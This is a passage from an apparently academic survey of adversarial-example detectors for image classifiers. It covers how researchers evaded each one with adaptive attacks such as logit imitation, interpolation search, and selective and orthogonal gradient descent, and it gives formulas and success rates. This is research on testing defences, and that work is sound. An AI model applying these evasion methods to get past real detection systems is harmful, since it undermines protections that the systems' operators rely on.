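The shift is also evidence of the true label, in this case "cat". Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the standardised shifts to correct the labels of flagged images. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on images perturbed with PGD from 2.6% to 92.7%.

The detector used several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and combined the results by vote. Its thresholds were set on separate clean and adversarial images, with a target false positive rate below 1%. On ImageNet, it caught at least 99.6% of PGD images across five classifiers, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

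Roth and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knows about the noise. This attacker runs PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, much as Carlini and Wagner had averaged over dropout patterns. For this test they allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Classifier | PGD images caught | False positive rate | Informed attacker's images caught | False positive rate |
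|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

Between 19% and 29% of the images made by an attacker who knew about the defence passed the detector, so Roth and colleagues overstate their results when they claim in the introduction that even such an attacker cannot evade it. They also tried an attack that followed the gradient through the test itself, but found that averaging over noise worked better.

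### Two ways to fail the test

The informed attack did poorly because it addressed only half of what the detector measures. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) separated the two halves by rearranging the formula. The predicted class's lead over another class is its logit minus the other class's logit. Before standardisation, the shift is the lead without noise minus the average lead with noise.

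An image can therefore fail because noise eliminates its lead, or because its lead was abnormally large to begin with. A clean photograph might have a lead of 8 that falls to 7.5 under noise, a shift of 0.5. A low-confidence Carlini-Wagner image might have a lead of 0.1 that becomes a deficit of 3, a shift of 3.1. A PGD image might have a lead of 40 that falls to 25, a shift of 15, even though noise never changes its label.

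Averaging PGD over random noise makes the wrong label more stable, but the attack still makes that label's lead over the others as large as it can. An adversarial image passes the test only if its lead is no larger than a clean image's and about as stable under noise.

### Imitating clean logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found such images within months of the detector's publication. For each class, they averaged the logits of clean images, giving a profile h, and the logits of noisy copies of those images, giving a profile h′. Their attack then moves an image's logits towards both profiles of the target class t:

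$$\text{minimise} \quad 0.25\,\|Z(x') - h_t\|_2 + 0.75\,\|Z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|_2$$

They ran 50 steps of PGD on this objective with a budget of 8/255, using a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes the clean and noisy logits and can learn any pattern in them. The table shows the share of adversarial images each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate, at the noise level where the detectors did best against imitation.

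| Attack | Log-odds test | Network trained on logits |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same loss, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitation of clean logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged a smaller share of the imitations than of clean images. Hosseini and colleagues then trained the detector network on imitations, and it caught 62.7% of new ones. When they added this network's loss to the attack's objective, the rate fell to 1.7%. Another 25 rounds of attacking and retraining raised the rate only to 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can rely on logits, but this claim is broader than their evidence, which came from one ordinary classifier and one small detector network.

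Roth and colleagues had not tested that classifier, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked the original code with a wide ResNet, for which the claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Instead of class averages, they copied the logits of a single clean image x_t from another class, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This objective does not involve noise. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. It caught fewer with ten because a detector that runs more tests needs looser thresholds to keep the same false positive rate. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over noisy copies of x′, the detector caught none.

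### Why imitation is enough

The detector uses only the logits of the image and of its noisy copies, so an altered image passes if these match a clean image's, as with detectors that use features. Matching only the logits computed without noise gives the predicted class a normal lead over the others. Noise may still erase that lead, but larger leads tend to withstand more noise. In a linear classifier, both the lead and the resistance to noise depend on the image's distance from the boundary between the classes. This probably explains why most of the images passed even before the attack took noise into account.

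The attacker does not need to know the thresholds or differentiate through the standardisation and the maximum over classes. The imitation objective also gives the search a stopping point, because it penalises a lead that is too large as well as one that is too small, whereas an ordinary attack keeps rewarding a larger lead.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the method to a 2016 paper by Sabour and colleagues, whose attack copied another image's values at an inner layer of the network. The method also works against other detectors that compute a score from features or logits, including the one attached to Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifiers.

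Imitating another class's logits may fail against a classifier trained to resist attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this is hard, and they leave open how well the log-odds test would work with such a classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the separate question of whether an attacker who can only submit images to the defence, and does not know what test it uses, could still find images that pass.

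### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

Yu and colleagues designed their detector to catch images with too large a lead as well as images that noise disturbs. Their subtitle, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", refers to the fact that almost every natural image has adversarial images close to it. They treated this as a sign that an image is genuine, and used two criteria:

- **Stability under noise.** The detector adds Gaussian noise and measures the L1 distance between the class probabilities before and after. A large distance suggests an attack.
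- **Closeness to a boundary.** The detector itself attacks the image and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class. A large number of steps suggests an attack.

Natural images can meet both criteria because a boundary lies nearby but few directions lead to it. Random noise almost never moves an image in one of these directions, while gradient descent quickly finds one. Yu and colleagues argued that an attacker cannot easily make an adversarial image that meets both criteria. An adversarial image just past the boundary changes its label under noise. One moved further into the wrong class keeps its label under noise, but the detector then needs many gradient steps to change it.

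A test of the argument used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After about 100 steps of an attack that optimised for stability, the adversarial images were as stable as clean ones. At about the same point, moving them to another class began to take more steps than it did for clean images.

Their full adaptive attack combined four terms:

$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

The first term rewards the wrong label, and the second rewards stability under noise. The other two simulate one step of the detector's own attack, towards another class or away from the current one, and reward a change of label. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, so that the attack would nearly always fool the classifier. The L-infinity bound was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

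On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%, and at least 26% at a rate of 10%. Feature squeezing caught almost none under a similar attack. The results for each criterion alone seemed to confirm that the two conflict. With a small learning rate, the noise test caught 58.5% of PGD images and the count of steps towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. With a learning rate ten times as large, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%.

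Yu and colleagues did not claim that their detector was impossible to evade. They acknowledged that it had a high false positive rate and took about five seconds to check a clean image. On CIFAR-10, its worst detection rate was 37%, at a 20% false positive rate. They advised against using the detector where natural images are not both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary.

However, this argument does not rule out a successful attack. Clean photographs meet both criteria, so the two are not incompatible in general. An attacker needs only one image that meets both within the perturbation budget, and the main evidence that none existed was that an attack optimizing a four-part objective had failed to find one.

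### Searching along a line

Tramèr and colleagues found these images without optimising either criterion. They ran 100 steps of PGD to produce a high-confidence adversarial image x′, and then considered the mixtures of x′ and the original photograph x:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

At α = 0 the image is the unaltered photograph, and at α = 1 it lies deep inside the wrong class. It crosses the boundary at some value in between. At a slightly larger α, the image is often stable enough to pass the noise test but still close enough to the boundary to pass the other test.

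Their first version tried 1,000 evenly spread mixtures. It took minutes per image because each check ran the detector's own attack, and it sometimes missed a point that a finer search would have found. A binary search worked better. If the image was stable but too far from the boundary, they moved it back towards the original. If it was close to the boundary but unstable, they moved it towards x′. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new x′.

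Within the perturbation budget that Yu and colleagues had used, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector detected none of the adversarial images on either dataset. Images very close to the decision boundary or very far from it could not meet both criteria, but thresholds loose enough to accept most clean images also accepted adversarial images at intermediate distances.

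Tramèr and colleagues also found a weakness in the code that Yu and colleagues released. Its version of PGD followed the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign, so its steps varied in size. The raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is unsure. The uneven steps slowed the adaptive attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran. They also made the detector's step count, which was meant to measure distance from a boundary, depend heavily on the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the usual version of PGD, but they did not test whether it would then have resisted their attack.

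### Thirteen defences and simpler attacks

These two detectors were among thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose from recent machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) to illustrate different ideas. They circumvented all thirteen. Four were mainly detectors: the two noise-based ones, a detector for speech recognition, and a set of detectors trained on adversarial images. A fifth defence, the generative classifiers, also had a rejection step, and the other eight only tried to label images correctly.

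A defence counted as circumvented if it was shown to be substantially weaker than its designers had claimed, even if its accuracy did not fall to zero. A few defences kept some robustness. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Earlier surveys had found few adaptive evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences had one in 2017 and about a third had one in 2018. Nearly all of the thirteen defences had one, although three papers lacked an explicit adaptive analysis. The designers knew that they should attack their own defences, but their attacks were too weak. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

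The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on one suitable objective, and adding terms only when that fails. Each extra term needs a weight, may conflict with the others and creates another chance for mistakes. An attacker can usually find out why a simple attack failed, whereas the failure of a four-term attack, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, has many possible explanations, including that the defence works.

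They also recommend a consistent objective, one where a better score always means a stronger attack. A small inconsistency can matter, as with the speech detector, which transcribes part of a recording and checks that this partial transcript matches the beginning of the full one. An attacker could push the partial transcript towards the current full transcript, but the full transcript keeps changing during the search, so the two goals conflict. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed both transcripts towards the phrase they wanted. Their attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

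The designers' own attack on the speech detector sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, because they can replace the whole recording, so the failures suggested a fault in the attack.

The simplicity of an attack's objective sometimes mattered more than its consistency. One defence took a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. This objective is not consistent, because fooling two networks is enough to win the vote, but it reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

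Tramèr and colleagues warned against turning their attacks into a standard test, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that the group broke completely, and researchers could not apply it directly to detectors.

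## Four later detectors and attacks that meet two constraints at once

An attacker facing a detector must make the classifier choose the wrong label and the detector accept the image. Many adaptive attacks combine these two constraints into one weighted sum. Bryniarski and colleagues argued that the sum often makes these attacks fail, and replaced it with gradient steps that work on one constraint at a time. They used these steps to evade four detectors from 2019 to 2021: honeypots planted during training, Dense Layer Analysis, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, and a test borrowed from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

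### Why a weighted sum can fail

PGD needs no weight for its budget, because clipping brings an image back inside. No similar shortcut returns an image to the set that a detector accepts, so attackers usually add the detector's score to the objective:

$$\text{minimise} \quad L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x') \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, g is the detector's score, which is negative when the detector accepts the image, and λ is the weight. Suppose the search could end at any of three images within the budget:

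| Image | Classifier's loss (target's probability) | Detector's score | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.4 | Sum at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 (5%) | −5.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| B | 0.20 (82%) | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.01 (99%) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Only image B fools both the classifier and the detector. The attack selects A when the weight is 1, but the classifier still labels A correctly, and it selects C when the weight is 0.1, but the detector flags C. B has the lowest sum only for weights between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the attacker does not know this range in advance.

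Image A is an example of what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. The search used part of its perturbation budget to lower a detector score that was already low enough, and it has not yet changed the label. For image C, the search wasted part of the budget on raising the classifier's confidence in a label it had already chosen.

The best weight can also change during a single search, and in the worst case no single weight works throughout. Carlini and Wagner saw the best value of the constant c change this way when they tried a loss built on probabilities. Their merged function G, used against second networks, avoided a fixed weight by always working on the largest competing output.

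### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Selective gradient descent removes the weight. At each step the attacker checks the current label and follows only one gradient:

$$\text{gradient used} = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x', t) & \text{if the label is not yet } t \\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if the label is } t \end{cases}$$

At image A, the attacker would work on the classifier alone, and at image C on the detector alone. The attack changes only a few lines of ordinary PGD. The attacker never adds the two gradients, so a much larger one can't outweigh the other. The rule treats the two constraints differently, because once the label is t, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score even if the detector already accepts the image. This gives the image some margin against a stricter threshold.

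The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and each step then undoes the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent deals with this by removing from each step the part that would affect the other constraint. While the label is not yet t, the attacker moves against

$$v = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\, \nabla g$$

Take an image with only two pixel values, a classifier gradient of (4, 0) and a detector gradient of (−3, 1). The attacker wants to lower both quantities. Their sum is (1, 1), and a small step against it lowers the classifier's loss by 4 times the step size but raises the detector's score by 2 times the step size. The sum therefore works against the detector objective. In the formula, the dot product of the gradients is −12 and the squared length of the detector's gradient is 10, so

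$$v = (4, 0) + 1.2 \times (-3, 1) = (0.4,\; 1.2)$$

The dot product of this vector with (−3, 1) is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so the step leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order, meaning for steps small enough that the gradient barely changes. The classifier's loss still falls, but by only 1.6 times the step size, compared with 16 times for a step against (4, 0). Once the label is t, the attack instead removes the classifier's direction from the detector's gradient. This leaves (0, 1), and a step against this vector lowers the detector's score without affecting the classifier's loss.

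The formula that Bryniarski and colleagues printed does not do this under standard notation. It subtracts the projection of the detector's gradient onto the classifier's. In the example, that projection is (−3, 0), so the result is (7, 0), a longer step in the original direction that makes the image more detectable. They write that the step should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so they presumably intended the version above. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors to resist attacks, reprints the projection in the same form.

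### Honeypots planted in training

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tried to give adversarial images a detectable property, whereas most detectors look for one the images already have. During training, they planted deliberate weaknesses in the classifier, which they called trapdoors or honeypots. These weaknesses offer the easiest route to the wrong label, so an attacker's search should find them before any natural ones, and the detector is built to recognize them.

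A trapdoor is a faint pattern tied to one class. To protect all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Shan and colleagues gave each class its own pattern of five 3 by 3 squares of random noise, scattered over the image. They blended the pattern in at 10% strength, so a pixel value of 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250 = 115. The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and, at the same time, to assign any image with a class's pattern to that class.

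After training, the defender averages the features of many images containing the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature. The detector compares the features h(x) of a new image with the signature S of the predicted class by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h(x), S) = \frac{h(x) \cdot S}{\|h(x)\|\,\|S\|}$$

which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

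With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from six attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Shan and colleagues tested it on digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and the faces of 1,283 people. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. High-confidence images, which had defeated the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, were if anything easier to catch, because a longer search is more likely to end in a trapdoor. Attacking a copy of the classifier without trapdoors didn't help, because at most 3% of the resulting images fooled the protected classifier.

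Shan and colleagues also proved that an adversarial image whose features closely resemble those of a trapdoored image will very probably fool the classifier. The defence depends on the converse, that every attack must end in a trapdoor, and they acknowledged that their proof does not establish this. If other adversarial images exist within the budget, an attacker who penalises similarity to the signature may find them.

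### Carlini's partial break and the reply

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for such images on an early version of the code. His first attack used the ordinary weighted sum, with cosine similarity as the detector's term. He found by hand that a weight of 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, within the usual budget of 8/255. Shan and colleagues had claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 even for adaptive attacks with a budget 6.3 times as large. They had tried the same formulation, and Carlini could not explain why their attack had failed.

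His improved attack alternated between the two objectives and made each classifier step orthogonal to the detector's gradient, an early form of the method above. (The printed formula again differs from the standard one, because it divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is correct only if the lengths are equal.) The AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the images at a false positive rate of 10%. Carlini finished the attack two and a half hours after first opening the code, and he published a recording of his screen.

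He also found that hiding the signature would not help. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoors by design, so an attacker can estimate the signature by making many ordinary adversarial images and averaging their features.

Shan and colleagues agreed in the final version of their paper, which includes both attacks, that both attacks break the basic defence. They proposed computing the similarity from a small random subset of neurons that changes unpredictably while the system runs, and planting several trapdoors for each class. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic detector and about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attacker. When the attacker had to estimate the signature, the two changes together reduced success to below 40%.

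These results are preliminary, as Shan and colleagues said. Each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five models. A defence that lets through four attacks in ten is also still weak. An attacker could average over random subsets of neurons, as Carlini and Wagner averaged over dropout patterns. Carlini did not test the amended defence and left open whether a stronger attack would evade it.

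He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, used a different attack that does not require access to the model's parameters. They moved an image's features towards the average for clean images of the target class and away from those of adversarial images made beforehand to probe the detector. A further constraint kept the features within the range of clean ones. They report that this worked against several configurations and variants of the defence. Imitating the logits of clean images had already defeated the log-odds test. A related attack in *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) evades a trapdoor defence for text classifiers by searching for trigger words whose signatures do not match the trapdoors'.

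### Inner layers, paired classifiers and neighbouring pixels

Dense Layer Analysis, by Sperl and colleagues, builds on the 2017 detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers. It records the outputs of the classifier's dense layers, whose units each receive input from every unit in the previous layer. A second network, trained on these outputs for clean and adversarial images, determines whether to discard the classifier's answer. According to Bryniarski and colleagues, Sperl's team reported 73.9% accuracy against the worst of its five attacks. The new attack could use the second network's loss as the detector's objective without any changes.

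The sensitivity inconsistency detector, by Tian and colleagues, starts from a conjecture about the boundaries between classes. Adversarial images should lie near sharply curved parts of a boundary and clean images further away. If the boundary shifts a little, an adversarial image may then change its label while a clean one keeps it. To produce such a shift, the defender trains a second classifier with the same structure, which sees the image through a weighted wavelet transform (a way of separating coarse from fine detail). The detector takes the difference between the two classifiers' predictions for each class:

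$$S(x) = \big(f_1(x) - f'_1(x),\; \ldots,\; f_K(x) - f'_K(x)\big)$$

If the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, the difference for that class is 0.6, which suggests an attack. The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.95 against each attack they tried. An attacker who knows the design can look for an image on which both classifiers make the same mistake, much as earlier attackers found images that were classified the same way with and without blurring.

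Liu and colleagues designed the steganalysis detector for large photographs. In a natural photograph, neighbouring pixels have related values. A message hidden in the image disturbs these relations, and an adversarial perturbation should too. The detector's features, known as SPAM, describe how likely one difference between neighbouring pixels is to follow another. In a row of pixels with values 100, 101, 101 and 103, subtracting each value from the one before it gives −1, 0 and −2, so the transitions are from −1 to 0 and from 0 to −2. The detector estimates the probability of every such transition between differences from −3 to 3, in each of eight directions. Averaging the four straight directions and the four diagonal ones separately gives two tables of 49 probabilities, or 98 features per image.

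Counting transitions, like rounding pixel values, gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with a sum. Three differences of 2 add up to 6, and dividing by 2 recovers the count of 3, but if one difference becomes 2.1, the result moves to 3.05. Gradient descent can follow this change. As printed, the formula divides by zero for differences of zero, so it cannot be the complete method.

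### Results against the four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, and chose each target class at random from the wrong ones. They mainly measure success at a 5% false positive rate, where an attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class and the detector does not flag the image. They also report success with the detector's threshold set to flag half of all clean images, which no real service could tolerate. They tested the steganalysis detector on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

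| Detector | Success implied by the defence's own paper | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

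At a budget of 0.031, about the standard 8/255, the best attack on each detector succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. The smaller budget is more informative because the detectors' results differ. Dense Layer Analysis did best there, stopping 17% of the selective attacks.

Neither form of the attack is always better. The orthogonal version did much better than the selective one against honeypots at the 50% threshold, but succeeded less than half as often against Dense Layer Analysis at 5%. This may be because orthogonal steps can be slow, as in the worked example, where the step made a tenth of the progress on the classifier. When the two gradients strongly oppose each other, removing the conflicting part leaves little of the step.

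The 50% columns also show how each detector scored the adversarial images relative to clean ones. A threshold that flags half of all clean images would pass about half of any adversarial images whose scores are distributed the same way. The 93% success rate against honeypots therefore means the detector scored most of the adversarial images as cleaner than a typical clean one. The 54% for steganalysis suggests that the adversarial images scored about the same as ordinary photographs, and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5. Bryniarski and colleagues report that they struggled to push an image's score below that of its original.

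### How far the results reach

Bryniarski and colleagues claim in their abstract, and again in the version published at ICLR in 2022, that their attack reduced the accuracy of all four defences to 0% while the detectors caught 0% of the images. This holds at the larger budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. At the smaller budget of 0.01, some attacks failed against three of the four detectors. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates against honeypots at the 50% threshold and a budget of 8/255. The rate is above 99.9% in the text, but in the table it is 92% for the orthogonal attack and 62.8% for the selective one.

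The evidence is firmest for honeypots and Dense Layer Analysis, because in both cases the attackers started from the designers' code and trained models, and the designers confirmed that the resulting images evaded their detectors. The honeypot result may not cover the strongest form of the amended defence, however. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a detector that ignores the same random set of neurons when it builds a signature and when it checks an image, but Shan and colleagues had proposed changing the set unpredictably during use.

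The steganalysis result is weaker because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the detector. The original, written in MATLAB, passed the SPAM features to an ensemble of linear classifiers that had no useful gradient. They trained a three-layer neural network on the features instead, and argued that the ensemble was not fundamental to the proposal. Their attack shows that an attacker can control the features well enough to fool one classifier trained on them, but the original ensemble might respond differently to the same images. Bryniarski and colleagues also left out a second, richer set of features from the detector's paper, which they expected to add little.

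The experiments do not isolate how much the new steps contributed, because the tables compare them with attacks by the detectors' designers, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same models. Carlini's work on honeypots comes closest to that comparison. The detector's AUC was 0.46 against the weighted sum and 0.02 against alternating, orthogonal steps. The weighted sum had already made that detector useless, so a good choice of weight may explain much of the gap between the designers' results and later ones.

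Bryniarski and colleagues suggested that automated tools such as AutoAttack could adopt their steps, which would make them easier to apply to detectors. They also discouraged researchers from running the attack on new defences without understanding the attack's design. Avoiding perturbation waste does not help if the detector's gradient is misleading, as it was for the SPAM counts until the attackers replaced them.

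## Detectors trained against attackers who know them

A defender can also train a detector on images produced by an adaptive attack. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues added images from the attack that had defeated their inner-layer detector to the detector's training set. Later defences were built around such training. One still missed more than half of the adversarial images, compared with nearly all for simpler detectors.

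### The inner attack and the outer update

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to make classifiers resistant, does not rely on a fixed set of adversarial images but produces new ones against the current network throughout training. For a detector with weights φ, the defender solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\left[\underset{x}{\text{avg}}\; L_\phi(x, \text{clean}) \;+\; \underset{x}{\text{avg}}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\phi(x', \text{adversarial})\right]$$

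L is the detector's loss. The maximum is the inner attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the altered image that the detector most confidently but wrongly classifies as clean. The minimum is the outer update, which changes the weights so that the detector flags that image and still accepts clean ones. The two steps then repeat.

Suppose the detector gives an ordinary PGD image a 99% probability of being adversarial, but the inner attack finds a version that the detector scores at only 2%. The loss is 0.01 on the ordinary image and 3.9 on the new one, so nearly all of the correction comes from the image that evaded the detector.

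Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with PGD or a similar search, and the detector learns only from the images that the search finds. Tramèr and colleagues studied this problem in ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. With adversarial training, ME-Net's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images appeared to be 50%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 32% by averaging their attack over the random choices of pixels. Adversarial training alone gave the same type of network more than 40%. The attack used to train ME-Net did not average over these choices, and was probably too weak to teach the network much.

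### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. The detector for class k, written h_k, learns to accept clean images of class k and to reject images of every other class, however an attacker alters them within the budget:

$$\min_{\phi_k}\;\left[\underset{x \text{ in class } k}{\text{avg}} L\big(h_k(x), 1\big) \;+\; \underset{x \text{ in other classes}}{\text{avg}}\;\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(h_k(x'), 0\big)\right]$$

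The training is asymmetrical because the inner attack alters only the images from other classes. This attack targets only the detector. A real attacker must also fool the classifier and so has fewer images to choose from. A detector with a low loss against the inner attack therefore also has a low loss against a joint attack on the detector and classifier.

The detectors can be used in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier assigns a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative version uses only the detectors. It assigns the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

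Yin and colleagues claimed a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a limited budget but did not prove it. Their evidence was that stronger versions of PGD hardly helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the first two detectors had AUCs of 0.922 and 0.953 against 20 steps, and 0.920 and 0.950 against 500. Training with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used for their CIFAR-10 classifier did not make the detectors robust.

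They also set a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images and measured how far an attacker had to move an image for every adversarial image to pass. The average L2 distance was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 3.68 and 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner had needed against dropout. The MNIST figure came from detectors trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any digit uniformly grey, so that no classifier can recover its label, but a detector can still reject grey images. The AUC of the first two detectors stayed above 0.997 at this budget.

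Yin and colleagues first attacked the integrated version with the merged function that had defeated second networks in 2017. The search stalled, with the classifier's outputs switching back and forth while the detectors kept flagging the image. They then attacked the classifier until it gave a wrong label, and only then the detectors, an approach similar to the later selective gradient descent.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to resist their attacks because it was simple and its designers had tested it sensibly, but they found one fault in the test. Once the designers' attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector had the highest score, although only the detector for the predicted class decides whether the image passes. If the classifier labels an altered cat "dog", raising the truck detector's score uses up the allowed perturbation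 without helping the image pass.

In their own attack, they chose a target class, made the classifier output it by a small margin, and then raised only that class's detector score. They ran 100 steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the integrated version's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack reduced the generative version's accuracy from 55% to 37%, slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

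The defence was therefore weaker than claimed, though not useless. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would reduce its accuracy much further. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Images that fooled the detectors also had visible features of the wrong class, as is common with robust models.

### Fine-tuning on orthogonal gradient descent

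*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, by Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, applies adversarial training to a single detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. Their method, RADAR, starts with a standard image network converted to give two answers, clean or adversarial. After 20 rounds of training on ordinary PGD images, the detector recognises such images almost perfectly. Another 20 rounds then repeat the following steps:

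1. Take a batch of clean images and run orthogonal gradient descent on each, against the classifier and the current detector together.
2. Combine the clean and altered images into one batch, half of each.
3. Update the detector's weights to separate the two halves.

The attack took 100 steps within a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget. Producing the training images for each update therefore took about a hundred rounds of gradient computation, so Lapid and colleagues saved time by using only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained six detectors on each dataset. The table gives average results against orthogonal gradient descent, with attack success measured at a 5% false positive rate.

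| Images | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

After training, the most successful attack was selective gradient descent, which succeeded 6% of the time against one CIFAR-10 detector. Most detectors also kept an AUC of at least 0.99 when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training. Lapid and colleagues report that the system withstood 99.8% of orthogonal attacks at the standard budget of 8/255. ContraNet, which compares an image with one generated from its predicted label, withstood 89.8%.

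A rate of 99.8% would make the detector far more robust than the best classifier in *Auto-ART*, which labels 71% of attacked images correctly, but the designers' own measurements suggest that their attack was too weak. When they varied the budget, the attack succeeded more often with smaller changes. Its success rate reached 17% for some detectors and budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with at most 5% for orthogonal gradient descent at 16/255. Any image within a smaller budget is also allowed at 16/255, so a perfect search would never do worse with the larger budget. The search must have missed images that evade the detector, probably because it kept making large changes like those in the training set.

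The step size may be part of the reason. Each step changed a pixel value by up to 0.03, nearly half of the 16/255 budget. If Lapid and colleagues kept this setting at 8/255, a single step covered almost the whole budget and the search could hardly make fine adjustments. After the new training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a much higher value instead of quickly falling to zero as it had before. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also level off like this if the search had got stuck.

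No one appears to have published an independent re-test, so the true bypass rate is unknown. The attack defeated the same detectors before they were fine-tuned, so it can work, but it may still be too weak to test a detector trained on images it generated.

The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* presents leaving the classifier unchanged as a way to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. The classifier does keep its accuracy, but the user loses a correct label whenever the detector rejects a clean image that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

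### A verifier copied from the classifier

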